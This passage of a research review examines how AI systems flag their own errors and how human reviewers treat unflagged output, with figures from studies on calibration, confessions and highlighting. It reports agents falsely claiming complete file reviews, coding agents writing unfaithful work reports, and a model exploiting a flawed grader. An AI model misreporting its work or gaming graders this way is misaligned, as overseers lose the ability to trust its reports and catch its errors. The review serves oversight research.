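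| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Half of AI images | −0.09 | +0.019 (0.006 to 0.031) |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Disputed" | Two-thirds of false headlines | −0.08 | +0.007 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Rated false" | Two-thirds of false headlines | −0.11 | +0.013 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | All AI-written headlines | −0.02 | +0.008 (−0.01 to 0.02) |
| Altay, Andı and colleagues, no link | Two-thirds of false posts | 0.00 to −0.03 | +0.013 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
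| Altay, Andı and colleagues, with link | Two-thirds of false posts | −0.02 to −0.05 | −0.020 (−0.05 to 0.01) |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Six of the seven estimates for unmarked items are positive and lie between 0.007 and 0.019. Most of the studies without a significant result were too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. The effect is real in some settings, but at about one hundredth of the scale, it would matter little to a single reader.

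People also have less reason to infer anything from silence when corrections come from other users, because nobody expects commenters to examine every post. They have more reason to when a platform or an AI appears to check everything. The largest effect on unmarked items was the rise of 6.4 percentage points in sharing in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, where the stamps were conspicuous and participants knew how the fact-checkers had assigned them. But that experiment also marked more of the false headlines and asked about sharing instead of accuracy, so it is unclear which change caused the larger effect. Two groups in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment differed only in whether labels appeared on all eight AI-written headlines or on four of them. The labels had no significant effect on unlabeled headlines, but they lowered ratings of the labeled ones by only about three percentage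 points, so this was a weak test.

Warnings can also make people more suspicious in general. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a general message about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them, and it lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, think this kind of suspicion can hide an implied authenticity effect. They found almost no overall change in whether people thought unlabeled AI images were human-made. In their analysis, labels on earlier images made unlabeled ones seem more authentic but also made people more skeptical, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

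An AI's flags could both raise and lower an overseer's trust in unmarked text, since they suggest that the AI checks its work but also that it makes mistakes. If some overseers respond by checking less and others by checking more, the average amount of checking might not change, even though some people have begun to skip unmarked text. To identify those people, an experiment on document review would need to measure each person's checking both with and without flags.

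## How many of their own errors AI systems flag

In the headline experiments, researchers chose which false items would carry a warning. When an AI system flags its own work, what it flags depends on how it produces the flags. It can base a flag on the probabilities it assigns to its words, a confidence score it states, how well its several answers to one question agree, or a separate report on its own work. Researchers have measured all four, but they seldom report both precision and recall, and many studies report neither.

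### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, so highlighting the unlikely tokens in its text takes almost no extra computation.

The probability a model gives its wording reflects how predictable that wording was, which is not the same as how likely the statement is to be true. If "large", "big" and "major" would all fit a sentence, each may get a modest probability even though none is wrong, but a false date that is common in the training text may get a high probability. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *ConfidenceBench* that companies often don't give users access to these probabilities, and that training on human feedback can distort them.

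Internal confidence was useless for spotting errors in one small open model, LLaDA. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a set of trivia questions, the model's confidence averaged 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. LLaDA fills in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not carry over to ordinary chatbots.

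### Stated confidence

A developer can also prompt a model to state the probability that its answer is right, then flag every answer that scores below some threshold. Most studies of these scores test calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 did worse than guessing with honest 25% scores.

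The strongest models released since then seem better at estimating their own accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models from June 2026 were overconfident when telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, by up to 29 percentage points. But the average confidence of GPT-5.6-sol, one of the leading models in July, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested language models on 15 text-labeling tasks and reports a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 points for three recent Claude models and more than 15 points for the 16 others.

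A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. *MSQA* (2026) asked factual questions from many languages and cultures, and most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used a chart-reading quiz, on which GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. An overseer could not have told from their stated confidence which model's answers needed more checking.

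Even perfect calibration is a poor guide to precision or recall. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve it by giving every answer a confidence score equal to its overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right and states 90% confidence in all of them. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish its errors from its correct answers. Another model with the same accuracy might state 60% confidence on 200 items and 97.5% on the other 800, and be right exactly that often in each group. Flagging the 200 would catch 80 of its 100 errors, at a precision of 40%.

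Confidence scores are more useful for finding errors when they clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. In the portrait study, GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was only 8.5 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, and the largest difference for any model was 12.4 points. With differences this small, a threshold that catches most of the errors is likely to flag many correct answers too.

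The scores may also distort information the model has. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), predictions that a forecasting model gave a 93% chance came true 70% of the time. A probe, a simple statistical model applied to the network's internal activity, produced much better calibrated probabilities. But it separated right predictions from wrong ones no better than the stated scores did, so it would mainly help a developer choose a threshold. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that standard training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty, which may be one cause of overconfidence.

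### Wrong answers that repeat

A system can also answer the same question several times and flag its answer if the results differ. This works well on guesses, which tend to change from one attempt to the next. It fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, as it probably would if the error came from a mistaken belief.

To measure how large this problem is, Darshan and colleagues asked four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, factual questions from three collections and took three answers to each question. When all three answers were wrong, they called the error a "Ghost" if at least two answers agreed and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost error, a model answered all three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball.

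One measure of how well disagreement works as a warning signal is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A coin toss would score 0.5. Disagreement scored 0.80 to 0.96 on Flickering errors, but only 0.34 to 0.55 on Ghost errors. The gap between the two scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 across the 12 combinations of model and question set.

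Much of that gap exists by definition, because the researchers used agreement to sort the errors. They then kept the same groups but compared them on signals the sorting rule had not used: how much the wording and the meaning of the full responses varied. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations. These signals still compare the same three responses, so they are not fully independent of the sorting. For LLaDA, a stricter test that used only the steps by which the model produced a single response left a gap of about 0.1.

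Ghost errors made up between 16% and 77% of the errors, depending on the model and the questions. A system that flagged an answer only when all three attempts differed would miss these errors and flag the other 23% to 84%. The study doesn't report what share of the answers flagged this way would be wrong. Larger models may repeat their errors more or less often than the models in the study did.

A second model might expose some of the repeated errors. Of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and another model, Dream, failed, LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 181 while Dream's answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17.

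### Confessions and other self-reports

OpenAI's 4.4% figure for confessions is the share of all test answers in which the model broke instructions and didn't confess. Recall, the share of violations that the model confessed, therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. Recall would be about 91% if the model did so in half of the answers, but only 56% if it did so in a tenth of them.

One of OpenAI's experiments shows recall directly for one kind of failure. The company trained the model with a flawed grader, and the model learned to exploit the grader in its answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. OpenAI suggests that an honest account is easier to produce than a false one that convinces a grader. The company describes the work as a small proof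 of concept. A trick that the model carries out step by step is also probably easier for it to report than a factual error.

Confession training changes the same network that writes the answers, which could in theory make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this risk by training a small set of extra weights to report honestly and keeping them inactive while the model answers. It describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in other tests.

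*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested whether models could report habits that researchers had trained into them, such as inserting French into their answers. Its method had an average hit rate of 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method. The hit rate resembles recall, but it concerns a model's habits rather than errors in a particular answer. Also, one of the eight test settings was a control with no habit to report.

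### What agents disclose in ordinary reports

Most people see only the summary that an agent writes when it finishes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such summaries disclose unfinished work. They gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each to report how it had scoped its review. They used records of the agent's actions to determine which files it had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

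In 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 68%, the agent left at least one file unread. It disclosed this in its report in 152 of those runs, a recall of about 20%. In 53% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in the remaining 27% or so it didn't mention the gap. Recall ranged from 4% for GPT-5.6-luna to 41% for Claude Opus 5. The study doesn't measure precision, because it has one category for all complete reviews, whether or not the report wrongly mentioned a gap.

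The absence of a disclosure was therefore almost worthless as evidence that a review was complete. Of the 988 runs without a disclosure, 622 (63%) were incomplete, compared with 68% of all runs. That share would be higher if some complete reviews wrongly disclosed a gap. Agents missed more of the defects the researchers had planted when they disclosed a gap (77%) than when they did not (45%), although disclosures were also more common in a task whose defects were hard to find.

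These rates come from demanding tasks, and easier ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Training a model to admit one kind of failure may not be enough to make it admit others. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier rewarded models for admitting that a task was impossible, yet the three later GPT-5.6 models disclosed the gap in only 6% of their incomplete reviews.

Coding agents' reports on everyday programming also contain many unflagged errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim about the work was false or went beyond the evidence. One agent wrote "Done" after its tests had passed, but it had sent the code to the wrong place. The 37% doesn't show what share of their errors the agents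 flagged, because it leaves out the failures they reported correctly.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also flag a doubt by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it across 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to the software vendor Cosmic, which quotes the study. Claude also asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that its questions partly reflect how difficult the task is.

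These rates are not enough to calculate precision, which requires knowing how many of Claude's questions were necessary, or recall, which requires knowing how often Claude went ahead when it should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. Many of the stops also had little to do with possible errors. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request only 13% of the time. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Some of those interruptions may have come when Claude should have asked.

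### Recall for different kinds of error

Average recall can hide large differences between kinds of error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives the clearest figures on this, for invented numbers and claims in summaries of financial texts. The flags came from a separate, rule-based detector, not from the models that wrote the summaries. Two people checked a sample of the detector's verdicts. The last column is calculated from the counts in the paper.

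| Kind of invented content | Example | Precision | Recall | Error rate among unflagged summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 93% | 99% | 2% |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 95% | 53% | 40% |
| Implied quantity | "maintained stable debt levels" | 68% | 54% | 20% |

The detector's flags were about equally precise for both kinds of amount, but it missed almost half of the amounts without a currency. An overseer who judged it by its flags would have no reason to suspect this. The sample had only 35 to 88 real errors of each kind, and Li and Liu left out cases on which the two people disagreed. Those cases were probably harder, so the detector may do worse in practice.

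Telling a checker what kinds of errors to look for can improve both its precision and its recall. Yang and colleagues asked a separate checker, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims in the coding agents' reports. With a simple request, its precision was 79% and its recall 60%. When they also gave it a list of the ways in which such reports go wrong, precision rose to 91% and recall to 87%. The share of unflagged claims that were unfaithful fell from 9.8% to 3.3%. The checker could read the full record of the agent's work, which an overseer with only the report can't do.

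### Unflagged errors per 1,000 answers

None of the self-flagging studies above gives precision, recall and the base rate together, so this worked example uses a separate detector. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested one on 2,700 answers that language models had based on supplied documents. Human annotators judged that 943 of the answers (34.9%) contained something the documents did not support. The detector had a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 78.5%.

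In 1,000 such answers, one would expect 349 to be faulty. The detector flags 78.5% of these, or 274, and leaves 75 unflagged. Dividing the 274 correct flags by the precision gives 339 flags in total, so the 75 missed faulty answers are among 661 unflagged ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 274 | 65 | 339 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 586 | 661 |
| Total | 349 | 651 | 1,000 |

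About 11% of the unflagged answers are therefore faulty. This figure may be too low, because the detector was the best of five that the researchers trained in the same way.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were faulty and the detector flagged the same shares of faulty and sound answers, about 22 faulty answers would go unflagged, and 2.6% of the unflagged answers would be faulty. Precision would drop to 47%. The result depends just as much on recall. Smyth and colleagues' agents disclosed the gap in only about 20% of their incomplete reviews. If the detector's recall were that low, about 280 of the original 349 faulty answers would go unflagged.

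## How users check text in which a language model marks its doubts

The harm from an AI's unflagged errors depends on how carefully readers check the unmarked text. Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments in which people read text with a language model's doubts marked, but most measured how people handle the marked errors. A few, on computer code and translations, come closer to showing how the marks change the way people treat the unmarked parts.

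### When the marks fall on the error

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5, which marked no doubts. People using the tool took 1.6 minutes per comparison, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and did about as well on the first four comparisons. On the fifth, the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and only 47% of the people using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

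All 120 people in the second experiment used a similar tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other numbers in green. On the last comparison, where the model was likely to be wrong, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red highlights only and 58% with both colors.

The highlights worked because they led people to check. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once, 15 of the 31 with highlights made a useful follow-up query on the last comparison, compared with at most 2 of the 19 without. The extra queries took some time.

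Spatharioti and colleagues set up their experiment so that the model's errors would be flagged. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last comparison, so its wrong numbers usually came with a low probability. The experiment shows what flags can do when they mark the error, but not what happens when they mark other numbers and miss the wrong one.

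It also shows that people who saw text without any flags almost never checked it, so a missing flag could hardly have made people check less. Assuming that unflagged text is correct is a bigger risk for people who would otherwise check carefully, such as an accountant who reviews a report line by line.

The experiments date from spring 2023, so both models are now old. Later studies used newer models, and their results are less favorable to highlights.

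### Marks on words and on reasoning steps

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no marks. The others saw a doubt score for the whole answer, red shading behind uncertain words, or a diagram of the reasoning with a doubt score for each step. Everyone could open the links in the answers or search the web.

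| Doubt shown for | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |

Word-level marks raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, the only significant change in agreement. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both correct and wrong answers, though a second set of figures in the paper shows a rise of 11 points for wrong answers, from 47% to 58%. The marks were meant to make people more cautious, but people accepted the model's answers slightly more often and were no more accurate.

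This could be a case of people treating unmarked text as correct. The model was sometimes confident when it was wrong, and people may have trusted those wrong answers because they had little red shading. But the main results do not separate wrong answers that showed doubt from those that did not. If each person saw two wrong answers of each kind, there would be about 96 judgments per group, and only a difference of about 14 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

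Marks on reasoning steps made people check outside sources less. People who saw the marks opened links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no marks. They did not accept more wrong answers, perhaps because checking was not very effective in this task. Many people who checked still missed the error. The same drop in checking could do more damage where a check usually shows whether an answer is right, as with a figure in a company's accounts.

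The diagram may also have reduced checking by explaining the answer rather than by marking doubts. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can have this effect. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation supposedly written by a different AI that had checked the answer.

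| Help provided | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 72% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 65% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 87% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the average acceptance and accuracy in each group. Most of this loss does not show in overall accuracy, because people with explanations accepted almost all the correct answers. Overall accuracy was 81% with explanations and 86% with the whole article, a difference that could be due to chance.

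The explanations revealed only some of the errors. The researchers had prompted a model to justify each answer, but for some wrong answers it instead explained why the answer was wrong. For the other wrong answers, people read an explanation that presented the answer as correct. They had little else to judge by because they could not open the article. An overseer who can consult the source might do better.

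Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which doubt stated in words, as in "I'm not sure, but...", made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "there is an uncertainty" was less effective. As with the red numbers, the warning helps when it accompanies a wrong answer.

### Marking doubtful phrases or removing them

A developer could also hide doubtful content. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, had 148 IBM employees read short AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, the employees judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page.

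People made the right judgment 78% of the time with plain text and 66% of the time with every wrong phrase highlighted in orange. The figure was 86% when the researchers replaced the wrong phrases with "[..]" and 90% when they replaced them with vaguer wording. Each group had only about 30 people, and the only significant differences were between orange highlights and the two ways of hiding errors.

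The highlights were based on human fact-checks and covered every error, so anyone who followed them would have been right almost every time. The 66% result therefore suggests that people misunderstood or distrusted the highlights rather than trusted unmarked text too much. People opened Wikipedia less often with orange highlights than with plain text (37% versus 58%), although this difference could also be due to chance.

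Hiding errors made the task easier, because people no longer saw false statements they might believe. It also raised their trust in the AI from 3.2 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. That was reasonable here, since all the errors were gone. A real system would remove only the errors it detected. In the first table of AI output, it would remove 60 errors and leave 40, and readers might trust the remaining text more than they should.

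Coloring every phrase might reduce the ambiguity that unmarked text creates. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed 208 people answers in which either every phrase had a color from red to green or only doubtful phrases had one. People preferred the version with every phrase colored and found it easier to check than plain text. But the researchers measured only ratings, not whether people found more errors.

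Highlights cannot mark what a text leaves out. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested highlights on AI-written code. Highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to edit helped, but highlighting code that the model gave a low probability was often no better than highlighting nothing. Participants struggled with the idea that highlights might miss some errors. One pointed out that the code's only fault was a missing case, so there was nothing to highlight. Similarly, if an AI leaves a pending lawsuit out of a supplier report, every sentence in the report may be correct and unmarked.

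### Code reviews that start from an AI's list

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with programmers, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading comments. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a list of all the planted problems, which they believed an AI had written.

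GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews identified a median of 50% in their final reviews, the same as developers who had no AI review. The researchers conclude that the AI review biased the developers, who found hardly any planted problems beyond those it listed.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose there are 100 problems and the AI lists 42. If developers keep all 42 and finish with 50, they have found only 8 of the other 58. Developers without the AI also find 50, but they probably miss some of the 42 that the AI listed, in which case they have found more than 8 of the other 58. If they found 30 of the 42, for example, they found 20 of the other 58.

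This figure is an estimate, because it combines an average with a median and the main results do not give detection rates for the problems that GPT-4 missed. In the statistical model, the AI made almost no difference to the odds of identifying a planted problem, but the sample was small, and the data are compatible with the AI halving or doubling those odds.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review also seem to have concentrated on the places it had pointed out, rather than searching as widely as developers without AI. Reviews that started from GPT-4's had comments on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for reviews written without AI, although individual reviews covered about as many lines in both groups.

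The developers might have done so because they trusted the rest of the code or because checking the AI's comments took up their time. Neither the AI review nor the complete list saved time, and the AI review did not make developers more confident. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, which added mostly minor points to the final reviews.

Results from real projects also suggest that AI comments create work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

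### Planted errors in translations

An experiment with translations suggests the opposite. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in English-to-German translations and score each translation. Some started with errors already marked by a system based on GPT-4. To test the translators' attention, the researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and made sure the AI left it unmarked.

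Translators marked the inserted errors 71% of the time when the AI had marked other passages but not these errors, and 56% of the time without any AI marks. The lack of AI marks on these errors therefore did not stop translators from marking them, and the AI's marks elsewhere may have encouraged them to mark more.

However, translators without AI marks were more likely to score the damaged version below the original, doing so 86% of the time, compared with 76% for those with AI marks. Those without AI marks may have noticed the nonsense and lowered the score without marking the words. The AI's marks also lowered the scores of undamaged translations, which left less room for a further drop.

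The inserted errors were also much easier to spot than most errors an AI misses. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended with "squirrels are never". A translator reading a little less carefully would still notice that, but might overlook a plausible wrong date. The segments averaged 18 words and translators had to score each one, so they had less chance to skip text than the programmers did.

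The translators added no error marks to most of the segments that the AI had left unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the AI had high recall, but the result would have been the same if the translators had assumed that unmarked segments were correct.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 professional translators who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, rather than scoring them. Some translators saw no highlights, while others saw highlights based on earlier translators' corrections, the translation model's own uncertainty, or a separate error detector. Readers can use the published rates to calculate how much of the unhighlighted text translators changed, and compare that with how much of the same text translators changed when they saw no highlights at all.

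| Source of highlights | Italian: no highlights | Italian: highlights elsewhere | Dutch: no highlights | Dutch: highlights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier corrections | 3% | 8% | 11% | 6% |
| Model's own uncertainty | 4% | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Separate detector | 4% | 14% | 12% | 7% |

Dutch translators who saw highlights changed a third to almost half less of the unhighlighted text than those who saw none, as one would expect if they took unhighlighted text to be correct. Italian translators who saw highlights changed two to four times as much of it as those who saw none. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may affect how people use highlights. A simpler explanation is chance, since each group had only three translators. All three comparisons in each language use the same no-highlights group, so if the three Italians in that group happened to change very little,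 all three would show a rise.

Changes are also an imperfect measure of errors found, because translators often alter correct wording. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and missing negations, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them. The highlights covered most of these errors, so the gain again mainly shows the benefit of flags. Highlights did not consistently save time. With them, two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts (up to twice as slow) and two-thirds were faster on social media posts (up to three times as fast) than when they later worked without highlights.

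A few translators told Sarti and colleagues that they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights had missed errors. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), people found more of the serious translation errors with highlights than without, but some worried that relying on the highlights would make them less aware of errors elsewhere. People who recognize this risk may still not avoid it.

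An explicit verdict may sway people more than a missing highlight does. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspecting images for faults misjudged 43.1% of faulty items when the AI called the item intact, and 29.3% when it reported a fault but highlighted the wrong place. This result matches the mammogram finding that even a misplaced mark can help, but it compares two kinds of AI mistake, not people with and without an AI.

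### Sending only doubtful items to people

Some organizations might have people check only the items on which an AI reports low confidence. Every error the AI makes with high confidence then gets through. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5 mini on questions that included factual research, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using confidence scores to choose between the AI's answer and a person's raised this to 69.3%.

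Part of the problem was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of all items, so even perfect routing between them could have raised accuracy at most 8.9 percentage points above the AI's own. The AI's confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, so it was little help in identifying those items.

On questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching errors.

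### Getting people to check unmarked text

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own. They did not test this, but it should add little time beyond reading the AI review afterwards, because developers who saw that review first saved no time. In the translation experiment, AI marks saved only six seconds per segment (52 instead of 58), so a first reading without them would add little time there too.

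Reading the text before seeing the model's marks helps only if people actually search for errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on measures that force people to think for themselves, which can reduce reliance on an AI's wrong suggestions. In the cancer studies, however, delaying the computer's prompts did not significantly reduce misses on unmarked images, and people searched less when they knew that prompts were coming. Asking overseers to write down the errors they find before they see the marks might work better than just asking them to look first.

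Planted errors can show overseers that the AI misses things. After translators came across a planted error that the AI had not marked, they accepted 73% of its marks in the next document, compared with 84% in the document before. This shows a change in how they treated marked text, but Zouhar and colleagues do not report whether the translators also read unmarked text more closely. Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation gives better evidence that people look harder for what a system misses. In it, people who had experienced missed faults in training were far more likely to notice the next missed fault.

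The translation experiment used 12 planted errors per 100 segments, which take about ten minutes at 52 seconds each. Planted errors would have to resemble the ones an AI misses, and someone would have to remove them before the document was released.

None of these experiments tested random audits of unflagged items, but the time such audits would take is easy to estimate. At the speeds that Irons and colleagues measured, checking 100 unflagged answers would take about 76 minutes with the whole source and 55 minutes with the most relevant paragraphs. If 4.5% of the answers were wrong and people caught errors at the rates calculated above, either audit would find three or four errors.

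Planted errors show what share of errors an auditor overlooks. If an auditor catches 56% of the planted errors and finds five real ones among 100 unflagged items, those items probably contain closer to nine real errors. The number could be higher if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

Telling users that the AI leaves some errors unflagged takes almost no effort, but the wording matters. Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail were more promising. They helped people detect errors in an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that covered three kinds of task.

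A stated miss rate could be similarly specific, though none of these experiments tested one with AI-written text. In Du and colleagues' drone simulation, people who knew what share of threats the detector caught checked more often when it flagged nothing than people who knew how often the lack of a flag was correct. The developer of the financial detector described earlier could state that it misses almost half of the invented amounts that have no currency, so readers know which unmarked figures to look up.
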